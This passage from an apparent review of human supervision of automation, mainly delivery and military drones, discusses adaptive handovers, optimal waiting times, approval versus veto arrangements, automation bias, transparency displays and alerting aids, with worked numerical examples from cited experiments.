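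Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive automation evens out performance, because the 13 participants who received help in the first round of easier missions caught up with the three who didn't. Some catching up was likely anyway, because with only four map changes to detect, some of the three high scorers had probably been lucky and would do worse the next time.

In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested the timing of changes more directly. They suspected that earlier benefits might have come from the change itself, which could renew an operator's attention no matter when it happened. The level of automation changed with each participant's performance in one group and with the passage of time in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, although the level changed significantly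 more often in the performance-based group.

The groups differed in both the timing and the number of changes, so that result doesn't prove that timing is unimportant. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up with paired participants, in which one person's performance triggers changes and a partner gets the same changes at the same times. If the first person in each pair does better, matching the changes to the individual helps. If not, a company could use a simple timer instead of measuring its operators.

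Later tests have mostly compared adaptive help with no help. In *SAHRTA* (2020), a system for human-robot teams automated tasks that people were neglecting, and performance was better than with a version that didn't adapt. But the extra automation might have produced the same benefit no matter when it was switched on.

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used an eye tracker to decide when to give help. They had 25 people, mostly military cadets, protect a simulated convoy with three drones while watching several large screens. If a participant did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, and 88% said they had not noticed them.

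This system changes only the display, so a mistaken trigger adds a needless red box, which is easier to recover from than a mistaken transfer of control. The experiment again compared help with no help, so it can't show that cues triggered by gaze work better than cues that always appear. The system also gives no cue to operators who look at a change without noticing it. The researchers couldn't calibrate the eye tracker well enough to use the data from two of the 25 participants, so a company relying on eye tracking would need another arrangement for some operators.

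### Control that switches back and forth

Adaptive automation can remove the condition that triggered it. Suppose an operator is busy 80% of the time without help and 50% with it. If the software helps whenever the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and stops below 70%, its help will lower the figure to 50%, so it will stop. The figure will then return to 80%, and the software will start helping again.

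Engineers use separate thresholds for starting and stopping help so that the software doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. Suppose it starts helping when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and stops when that falls below 35%. It will then keep helping until the work itself has eased. An operator who is busy 35% of the time with help would be busy about 65% of the time without it, which is still below the threshold for starting again. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the reduction in workload from the help, which is 30 percentage points in this example.

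Separate thresholds don't resolve a disagreement between the operator and the software about what to do. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let either of them switch a ground robot between joystick control and autonomous driving. Their software compared the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed an ideal planner would achieve. In the first version, it smoothed the shortfall to ignore brief dips,

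new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous average,

and switched control when the average passed 0.07 metres per second. Starting from zero, the largest shortfall the system could register, 0.1, would have to last for 20 readings to cause a switch. Even so, this version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced it with a set of rules that, among other things, did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably getting it out of a tight spot.

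The new version did well in a simulated arena, though practice may explain part of that. Chiou and colleagues then had 12 people drive a real robot through a university building to find stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims.

| | Joystick only | Operator could switch | Operator or software could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Average workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
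| Average number of switches | None | 9.08 | 15.08 |

Participants finished significantly faster when only they could switch than when they had the joystick alone. When the software could switch too, their times did not differ significantly from those in either other condition.

The software made only 3.42 of the 15.08 switches. Operators made the other 11.66, more than when they had sole authority, probably because they were taking control back. For example, some drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the software took over before they had finished because it detected no progress towards the destination. The software could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each change, but these conflicts lasted longer than that.

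People took longer to finish when the software switched control more often. Chiou and colleagues point out that the conflict may have slowed them down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

A delivery drone could produce the same conflict. An operator might fly closer to a garden to check for a washing line, and the software might treat the pause as a delay and resume the descent. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator intends, explaining each switch, and letting the two sides negotiate instead of overriding each other. A simpler rule would leave control with an operator who has deliberately taken it until they give it back, but the drone would then need a way to distinguish an operator who has paused to check something from one who has left the desk.

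### How long to wait for an answer

Software that asks a person to decide needs a rule for how long to wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. One assistant mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time.

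No single time limit would have suited these users. They took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The researchers replaced the limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, asking again, and then deciding without them.

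For the simplest strategy, in which the software asks once and then acts, their equation for its expected value gives the best waiting time. Let *Qh* be the quality of the person's decision, *Qa* the quality of the automation's, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having delayed for *t* seconds, all on the same scale. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *F*(*t*) the probability that the person has answered by then. If the software waits at most *T* seconds, the expected value is

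*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*)[*Qh* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *F*(*T*)][*Qa* − *W*(*T*)].

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the other term covers those in which the automation has to act. Differentiating with respect to *T* gives

*V*′(*T*) = *p*(*T*)(*Qh* − *Qa*) − [1 − *F*(*T*)]*W*′(*T*).

Now divide by 1 − *F*(*T*), the probability that the person hasn't answered yet, and write *h*(*T*) for *p*(*T*)/[1 − *F*(*T*)], the rate at which a person who hasn't yet answered does so. Waiting a moment longer is worthwhile while

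*h*(*T*)(*Qh* − *Qa*) > *W*′(*T*).

The left side is the chance per second of getting an answer, multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be. The right side is the loss from waiting another second.

Suppose *h* is 0.2 per second, *Qh* is 0.9, *Qa* is 0.6 and *W* is 0.005*t*². The left side is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.01*t*, so the software should wait 6 seconds. The probability that the person has answered by then is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 6), or about 0.70.

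| Longest wait | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.600 |
| 3 seconds | 0.705 |
| 6 seconds | 0.725 |
| 12 seconds | 0.700 |
| Forever | 0.650 |

A limit of 3 or 12 seconds works almost as well as the best one, so a designer can choose a fairly good limit without exact figures. Less obviously, if the operator answers half as quickly, so that *h* is 0.1, the best limit falls to 3 seconds, because each extra second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

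When the software should act also depends on how the harm from delay grows. If *h* and the harm per second both stay constant, the comparison never changes, so the software should either act at once or wait indefinitely. In the headwind flight, delay does little harm for almost five minutes, after which the drone can no longer get back to the depot. The software should therefore wait nearly that long, leaving enough time to turn round.

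### Which inputs are hard to know

The response rate *h* probably falls as the silence continues, because silence is evidence that nobody is there. If there is a 20% chance that the operator has left the desk, and *h* is 0.2 when the operator is there, the chance that the operator has left rises to 45% after six silent seconds. Under these assumptions, the best wait in the example drops from 6 seconds to just under 4.

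The operator's response rate also starts near zero, because nobody can answer an alert before understanding it. Suppose the operator needs 2 seconds to read the message and then answers at a rate of 0.2. Software that applied the rule moment by moment would stop waiting immediately, because no answer can arrive at first and delay is already harmful. But waiting up to 6 seconds would raise the expected value from 0.600 to 0.642. A designer therefore has to compare the expected value of the whole wait with that of acting at once. If reading takes 3 seconds, the best wait has an expected value of only 0.592, so the software should act without waiting.

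Decision quality is harder to measure than response time. *Qa* may be lowest in the situations that trigger a request for help, so the automation's average success rate would be misleading. *Qh* depends on how long the operator has had to think and whether they were following the flight. A company could estimate both in a simulator, but only for problems it had thought to simulate. How bad a delay is is partly a value judgement, since someone has to decide how many late parcels are as bad as a crash.

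Gaining time can be more useful than calculating the perfect limit. A drone that hovers short of the crane, for example, might give its operator several minutes to decide instead of 15 seconds. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, such a delay is most valuable when the chance of a response is moderate, because a person who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who is unlikely to answer won't use it. Repeated delays can also cause problems. One of their assistants postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

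### Taking control back after a run of errors

The waiting rule covers one decision, but over a longer job a person may take control, correct a problem and hand the work back several times. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models these repeated handovers for an AI agent whose errors tend to come in clusters. Its running example is a coding agent, not a drone. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit can mislead it again.

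They represent the clusters with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. With one type of error, a simple version is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *a*e^(−*b*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where *μ* is the background rate, the *tᵢ* are the times of past errors, *a* is the extra rate after each one and *b* sets how fast it fades. Suppose the background rate is one error an hour, and each error adds three an hour, halving every ten minutes. The rate is four an hour just after an isolated error and 1.75 an hour 20 minutes later. A supervisor should be more willing to take over just after an error than 20 minutes later, even if the work looks equally good at both times.

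Yan and colleagues used records of AI agents at work to test whether past errors help predict new ones. In 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, a model that used the error history predicted the timing of new errors better than a similar model without it. Error history also helped predict errors in a separate set of 950 task runs. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional.

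In the control model, a person can direct the work and choose how carefully to check it, or leave the agent to work alone. The model balances the quality and progress of the work against penalties for operating, checking, instability and each handover. Yan and colleagues trained a supervisor by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and tested it in a simulation. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

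| | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned supervisor with the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned supervisor without the timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The timing of past errors made a large difference to the learned supervisor's performance. When it received the number of errors but not their timing, it did worse than leaving the person in control throughout.

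When the agent started in control, the person's share of the time was 0.9% with weak clustering, 46.4% at the standard setting and 73.6% with strong clustering. That share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% as the fixed penalty for human work rose from 25% below the standard setting to 25% above it. A higher penalty for each handover made the system more likely to leave control with whoever had started, so the starter did more of the work.

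These scores come from a simulator built on the assumption that checking prevents later errors, so they can't show that real supervisors would benefit as much. The simulated supervisor also learns of each error immediately, whereas a drone operator may not know that a wind sensor is wrong until several range predictions have failed.

The model is also unsuited to emergencies, because the supervisor sets a rate of switching instead of an exact moment. At a rate of 0.5 per minute, a takeover comes after two minutes on average, with only a 39% chance that it comes within the first minute. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model does not include.

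For drones, a more serious omission from the model is the time a person needs to readjust after receiving control. An operator who has been out of the loop may make poor decisions for the first few minutes. This would act like a larger penalty for each takeover, so on a flight that starts under automation, the best policy might be for the operator to take over less often but stay in control longer each time.

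## Approval, veto and default actions

When the software in the headwind flight calculates that the drone should turn back, it can wait for the operator to approve (management by consent), turn back unless the operator vetoes it (management by exception), or turn back without operator input (full delegation). The drone gets home in all three cases if the operator is attentive and agrees with the software, so the choice matters when the operator is distracted or disagrees.

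### What silence does

Suppose the operator is busy with another drone and never answers. The drone has 540 seconds of battery left and is 5 km from the depot.

| Arrangement | What the drone does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, no deadline | Flies on towards the customer | Comes down 300 metres short of the customer |
| Approval, with a four-minute deadline | Flies on for four minutes, then turns back | Reaches the depot with 52 seconds of battery left |
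| Veto within 20 seconds | Flies on for 20 seconds, then turns back | Reaches the depot with 316 seconds left |
| Full delegation | Turns back at once | Reaches the depot with 340 seconds left |

If the automation starts a turn when a four-minute approval deadline passes without an answer, the result is the same as with a four-minute veto period. The only difference is that an attentive operator can press "accept" to start the turn early.

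The ranking changes if the software lacks relevant information. Suppose a rescue helicopter is landing beside the return route. The operator has heard about it over the radio, but the drone can't detect it. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone flies towards the helicopter under every arrangement except approval without a deadline. Under full delegation, even an attentive operator can't stop the turn.

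How long the drone can wait also depends on what it does in the meantime. If it flies on, it has to turn back within 283 seconds, but it can wait 340 seconds if it holds its position and this uses the battery at the same rate. A good default action, such as holding above an empty field, keeps as many options open as possible.

### How long a veto should last

The best wait depends on how quickly operators answer and how quickly delay causes harm, but a veto window also has to be long enough for the operator to finish other tasks. In the earlier example, one operator has ten drones, each of which needs about a minute of help every 20 minutes. The table shows how often, with the corrected queue, a veto window would close before that operator was free to read the notice.

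| Length of veto | Vetoes that expire before the operator is free |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 34% |
| 1 minute | 22% |
| 2 minutes | 12% |
| 4 minutes | 3% |

With a 20-second limit, about a third of the drone's decisions would in practice be fully delegated, although the company could say that an operator had the chance to stop every one. The true figure would be higher, because the operator also needs time to read and check the message. Showing the requests with the shortest deadlines first would help.

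If the operator can reverse an action, the drone can act first and accept a veto afterwards. For example, it could turn back immediately and resume its course if the operator objected, losing a little battery charge. This doesn't work for irreversible actions such as dropping a parcel or cutting the motors.

### Consent and exception in multi-drone experiments

Designers also choose how many options the operator sees. A single recommendation to turn back is quick to approve, but it leaves out the playing field halfway, where the drone could land if the return route were blocked. A list of every landing site would include the field but take longer to read. Designers can compromise by showing the recommended action, the next best one, and the main reason each might fail.

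Experiments on drones have mostly compared approval with veto. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, summarise two by Ruff and colleagues, from 2002 and 2004, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. Management by consent had significant advantages over manual control. In the earlier experiment, it also gave better performance and situation awareness than management by exception, but the later one found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell point out that both experiments assigned one level of automation to the whole job, including flying, navigating and managing the mission. The results therefore can't show which of these tasks benefited from approval.

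In the experiment described earlier, in which 12 people each supervised four drones, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help with scheduling attacks. One group had the schedule as a table of text, and another had it as a coloured timeline. A third had the timeline plus warnings of busy periods and recommendations for easing them. The fourth had the timeline plus automatic firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

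In the easier session, the four groups did about equally well. In the harder one, the group with recommendations scored significantly lower than the other three, whose scores did not differ significantly. Automatic firing therefore gave no clear advantage over a table of text.

The recommendations were to postpone an attack, and the operator had to request each postponement from another authority. The group that received these recommendations averaged 27 requests in the harder session, more than any other group. The software's warnings were much less reliable 10 to 15 minutes ahead than five minutes ahead, but overloaded operators treated them all as equally likely to come true. This helps explain why they became so absorbed in rescheduling.

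Cummings and Mitchell treat this group as the closest match to management by consent and contrast its poor results with those of Ruff and colleagues. The match is loose because participants in the group couldn't press "accept" to have the software carry out an action, and had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. The experiment therefore can't show whether approval or veto works better for the same action.

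### Automation bias

During the missions, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message. Operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the harder session and one in the easier session. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in the harder session and two in the easier one, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%.

In the veto group, if an operator missed the cancellation and did nothing, the drone would fire. Operators in this group destroyed more cancelled targets than those with the plain timeline or the recommendations, although they had scored highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell suggest automation bias as the cause, which means following an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. Automation bias is related to complacency, but an operator can look at every recommendation without seeking reasons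 to reject it.

The evidence for bias here is weak. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the group with the text table also made more of these errors than the two groups in between. The operators with the text table had to press the fire button themselves, so deferring to automatic firing can't explain their mistakes. Heavy workload could explain the errors in both groups.

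The veto display may also have contributed. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a veto box that named the target and the action and counted down the seconds. The cancellation appeared in a separate message window, so an operator had to remember the message or search for it during the countdown. Putting "target cancelled" in the veto box would have made the check much easier.

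People can die when operators fail to veto an automated action. Mitchell and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had not recognised that the system was tracking friendly aircraft instead of enemy missiles.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose the delivery drone's recommendations are right 99% of the time and a proper check takes 30 seconds. An operator who checks 100 recommendations spends 50 minutes to find one mistake, and may miss it. Pressing "accept" each time takes a couple of minutes and is right 99 times. After a few weeks, many operators will stop checking, especially if other drones are waiting.

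A company can't tell from its acceptance records whether an operator has stopped checking recommendations, because a careful operator also accepts almost all of them. Response times are more informative. If an operator accepts a message in one second when it takes five to read, the approval adds nothing. A better test is to include wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and count how many the operator stops.

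Even careful checking can do harm if operators reject good recommendations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the operator rejects 5 of those along with 2% of the 990 good ones. That makes about 20 unnecessary rejections for 5 useful ones. Before counting the operator's time, requiring approval is then worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a mistake is more than four times the harm of an unnecessary rejection. That is probably true for a landing beside a school, but probably not for a choice between two equally safe routes.

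The rate of unnecessary rejections may be well above 2%. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. When the vehicle stopped and prompted participants for a decision, they could let it continue or take over. In all the cases Andersson and Othman analysed, the vehicle's own camera showed a clear path.

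Participants took over in 7.6% of cases (about 10 of 132) when the drone's picture also showed a clear path, and in 31.8% (about 42 of 132) when the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Many gave weight to an outdated picture rather than simply accepting the default. Participants took no longer to decide when the pictures conflicted, perhaps because they had seen the obstacle in the drone's view before the vehicle stopped.

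Participants also rated the system as less reliable when it asked them for a decision (4.66 out of 7) than when it decided for itself (5.15), although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman suggest that a request for help may look like weakness. They also note that participants saw the vehicle drive on safely when it decided for itself, while the videos in which it asked ended as soon as the participant chose.

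### An autopilot that avoids danger by itself

If operators are too busy to judge a recommendation, the automation may do better by acting alone. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) compared two autopilots in a flight simulator. The 28 participants, who were not acting as pilots, sat in the cabin and identified ships along a coast. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

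One autopilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around the danger zones by setting new waypoints. The other avoided the zones by itself, using what engineers call a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance to the edge of a danger zone. In its simplest form, the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

so the aircraft may close in on the zone only at a speed proportional to the distance left. With *α* = 0.1 per second, for example, it may approach at up to 100 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, at 20 from 200 metres, and not at all at the edge. Several times a second or more, software like this picks the permitted command closest to the one the autopilot wanted. The operator doesn't have to approve anything.

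With few ships, damage was negligible with both autopilots. With more and faster ships, damage rose when participants had to steer round the zones, but usually stayed low with the autopilot that avoided the zones itself. Missions took longer with that autopilot, but it still scored better when damage and time had equal weight. A company that needs fast missions, or one flying cheap aircraft, might weight them differently.

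Agbeyibor and colleagues also conclude that the self-avoiding autopilot made results more predictable. With many ships, the middle half of its scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for the other autopilot. But this measure excludes the extremes, where the worst failures were. When danger zones overlapped, the software sometimes couldn't find a command that satisfied the rule for all of them. The aircraft then flew on into a zone without warning and took damage unless the participant noticed and steered away.

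Some participants did not notice, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. They also report that awareness fell when the autopilot avoided danger by itself. With many ships, 44.4% of participants in that condition answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer round the zones. However, the questions differed between the two conditions. The example given for the first is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. For the second, it is how many red targets had appeared, with answers within one counted as correct. The drop may therefore partly reflect a harder question. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with either autopilot.

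The participants were also on board a simulated aircraft rather than controlling a drone over a radio link. The experiment is still good evidence for letting automation avoid obstacles without approval, provided it tells the operator when it can't. The automation gave no warning when it found no safe route, and such a warning would have served as a request for the operator to take over.

### Feeling responsible and having influence

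Companies and regulators often keep an approval step so that a person remains responsible. Philosophers and engineers use the term meaningful human control for the view that people should keep control of, and responsibility for, what automated systems do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) describe its two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person.

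An approval button doesn't guarantee that a drone's behavior tracks human reasons or that the person approving an action can judge it. If a delivery drone avoids a school because its operating company told it to, it is tracking a human reason even though nobody approved the turn. If an operator has two seconds to approve a landing they can't see, the record shows their approval, but they had no real chance to judge the landing. George and colleagues build on later work that adds further requirements, including that people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome and know that they are responsible.

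They tested how drivers experience this in a driving simulator with 24 participants. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. In one mode, they shared control of the steering with the automation. In the other, they traded it, turning the wheel firmly to take over and letting go to hand it back. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

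Drivers' feelings were a poor guide to how well they controlled the car. Those who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that late corrections have to be larger, so they may feel more like control. Drivers also felt the car understood them better when it resisted their steering less, although it was following a recorded path and couldn't adapt to them.

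Drivers rated their responsibility as fairly high in both modes, with no significant difference. George and colleagues, who had told the drivers to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, conclude that telling people they are responsible may be enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system limits what they can do.

These findings are tentative because only two of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour were statistically significant, including the reversed one. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in 15 tests.

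In the Chalmers experiment, participants rated how responsible they felt for the mission at an average of 3.85 out of 7 when the vehicle prompted them to decide, and 2.94 when it decided automatically. They rated their mental workload almost the same in both cases, at 6.27 and 6.46 out of 20. Andersson and Othman recommend designs that prompt the operator to decide, partly because they seem to increase the operator's sense of responsibility without adding workload.

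But each video stopped as soon as the participant chose, so the choice never changed what the vehicle did. Being asked still made participants feel more responsible. Those who chose to take over didn't have to drive, which probably also kept their workload low.

The two experiments measured responsibility on different scales, so their averages can't be compared. Both suggest that people's sense of responsibility depends on the role they are given at least as much as on their influence over the result. This is a danger for operators, because a company could add an "accept" button that makes them feel responsible and lets others blame them, without giving them the time or information to stop a mistake.

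Operators' actual influence has to be measured separately. The company could give operators wrong recommendations in a simulator, at a realistic pace and with the usual number of drones, and count how many they stop in time. If they stop very few, a veto leaves operators to take the blame for decisions the software is effectively making.

### Which decisions to leave to the operator

Approval is most useful when the operator knows something the drone doesn't, as with the rescue helicopter, or when the drone faces a situation its designers never considered. It also suits choices between different kinds of harm. Software can estimate the chance of damage at two landing sites, but a person has to decide whether to risk hitting a greenhouse or interrupting a funeral. The law may also require human judgement for some decisions.

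Requiring approval is hardest to justify when there are only seconds to act. In the crane example, the operator's response took up 11 of the 15 seconds available. If the drone can find a way round by itself, waiting for approval only brings it closer to the crane. The problem grows with the number of aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, argues that one person answering requests in sequence can't choose routes, prevent collisions and restore radio links for a team of aircraft before the situation changes again. The paper proposes leaving urgent movements to the aircraft, while the person sets goals and limits, authorises important actions and handles exceptions.

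Setting limits is a form of advance approval. An operator who decides before take-off that the drone may not land on a school field has more time to think than one who is asked during the flight and has 20 seconds to answer. But advance rules can only cover situations someone has foreseen, so the drone still needs a way to request a decision from the operator in other situations.

The same drone can therefore use different arrangements for different actions. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) proposes giving each task its own set of modes. A landing, for example, could be manual, automatic with no chance to intervene, or automatic with a veto that lets the operator disconnect the autopilot and land manually. Cummings and Mitchell argue that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, where a mistake would have severe consequences, but acceptable for lower-risk work such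 as reconnaissance.

For the delivery drone, the division might look like this.

| Action | Arrangement | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving round a crane | Full delegation, with a report afterwards | The drone swerves, then holds position |
| Turning back in a headwind | Veto | The drone turns back |
| Landing somewhere not on the approved list | Approval | The drone flies to the nearest approved site it can still reach |
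| Lowering a parcel near people | Approval | The drone keeps the parcel and returns |

Actions that need approval also have a fallback, because a drone can't wait in the air indefinitely. If no one approves a landing at an unlisted site, the drone must leave for an approved site while it still has enough battery to reach one. If no approved site is in range when the problem starts, the drone will have to land somewhere without approval, and the company has to decide before take-off how the drone should choose the place.

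## Displays and controls that keep the operator informed

A message that reads only "Turn back?" gives the operator no basis for a decision. To approve or veto the turn sensibly, the operator needs to see the software's information about the wind and the battery.

Designers call this transparency, though some engineers use the word in the opposite sense, for an interface so smooth that people forget it is there. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) defines transparency as showing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the headwind flight, these three layers might look like this.

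| Layer | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| What | Flying to the customer at a ground speed of 5 metres per second |
| Why | Headwind of 10 metres per second. Ten minutes to go, nine minutes of battery |
| Next | Will come down 300 metres short. The depot stays within reach for 283 seconds |

The layers roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In the most widely tested model of transparency, the display also shows how uncertain its predictions are.

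### Seventeen experiments on transparency

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments, about half of them in military settings, that compared less transparent displays with more transparent ones. Nine measured situation awareness, and five of those found that it improved on at least one measure. Workload rose in only two experiments. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and in the other, people had more text to read.

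Transparency improved performance most clearly when people had to accept or reject recommendations. In three experiments, it helped them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, while a fourth found no effect. People answered faster in two experiments, more slowly in one and at the same speed in another.

Giving reasons seems to help more than reporting activity. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators rated their awareness higher when messages identified both the failed equipment and the cause, but not when they left out the cause. Predictions add little if people can already guess them. In another experiment, a robot announced that it saw an obstacle on one side and would turn the other way. Adding "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's awareness.

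Where the information appears also matters. When Skraaning and Jamieson gave operators separate screens showing what the plant-wide automation was doing, the operators detected fewer problems in the plant itself, possibly because the extra screens drew their attention away from it. The point where a drone's battery will run out should therefore appear on the map the operator already uses, not on a separate page of explanations.

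Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people without relevant expertise. All of them added information cumulatively, so when the fullest display worked best, the last layer of information might have helped by itself or only in combination with the others.

### Questions that keep a supervisor thinking

A transparent display does little for an operator who isn't paying attention. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to keep supervisors thinking by asking them questions. Eight staff and students at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, watched automation manage simulated air traffic at twice normal speed. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer.

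In some sessions the questions were mostly about the present, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. In others they required more prediction, such as whether a conflict between two aircraft would become critical in about a given number of minutes. The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, and the participants took over.

Workload rose less at the takeover when the earlier questions had required prediction, especially after the longer wait. But participants did not control the traffic significantly better. No two aircraft came closer than the required 5 nautical miles in any session, so there was little room for safety to improve.

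Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of question but had no condition without questions, so their experiment can't show that asking questions is better than asking none. They doubt that the tool suits real control rooms, because it distracts people and gives them no practice at manual control. They suggest using it in training.

Answering prompts also takes time away from other drones. If each answer takes 15 seconds, a prompt every 100 seconds uses 15% of an operator's time. The operator of ten drones in the earlier example was already busy half the time, so the prompts would raise that to 65%, close to the 70% at which performance tends to fall. The software could hold prompts back whenever a drone needs help. A good prompt for a quiet moment would be "If this drone turned back in five minutes, could it still reach the depot?"

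### Showing what changed during an absence

While an operator spends two minutes helping one drone, the readings from nine others change. To help operators notice such changes, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested an arrow beside each reading that had recently risen or fallen by a significant amount. The arrow stayed on the screen after the reading settled.

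Twenty-two students monitored nine readings from a simulated ship whose computer used thrusters to hold it in position. In half the scenarios, the students had to turn to another task for about two minutes. When an alarm sounded, they checked the readings and chose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to detaching the ship.

| | Correct responses | Workload, out of 150 | Self-rated awareness |
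|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 78.6 | 58.5% |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 67.3 | 64.8% |
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 49.6 | 64.3% |
| Not interrupted, with arrows | 70% | 52.7 | 63.7% |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost to the level of students who had watched throughout. The arrows helped less with speed. Interrupted students took 23.9 seconds to respond with arrows and 26.4 without, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test. Uninterrupted students without arrows took 14.6 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that people returning to a task first have to remember what they were doing, and the arrows don't help with that.

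The arrows did not measurably help students who had been watching all along. These students became less accurate, though not by a statistically significant amount, and they complained that the arrows were distracting. A drone display could avoid this distraction by marking changes only when an operator returns to a drone after a period of not watching it.

It should also compare each reading with its value when the operator last checked that drone. The arrows in the experiment responded to changes over five seconds, so they could miss a slow drift. If a strengthening headwind cuts the delivery drone's ground speed by 0.1 metres per second every second, the speed falls from 15 to 5 metres per second in 100 seconds, but by only 0.5 metres per second in any five-second period.

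### Warnings through touch

A vibration can alert an operator who is looking at the wrong screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles approached. Participants had camera views, a vest with 40 vibrating motors, or both. A buzz on the back showed the direction of an approaching vehicle. In the drone scenario, a buzz on the chest or abdomen also showed whether it was coming from above or below.

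| | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Self-rated awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Overall, people rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without the cameras, than with the cameras alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays.

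The scoring partly explains the odd result that people with blank screens felt more aware than people who could see. The scale adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation is, so people score higher if the task merely feels easier. In the drone scenario, lower demand accounts for about 59% of the vest's advantage over the cameras. Only the combination of vest and cameras significantly improved ratings of understanding.

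Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but Wang and colleagues do not say how often these answers were right. The vest also had an advantage in the comparison because it signalled the direction of each danger, while people using the cameras had to find the danger themselves. An arrow on the screen might have helped just as much. In a control room supervising ten drones, the vest would also need to indicate which drone was in danger.

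### Tools for checking the software

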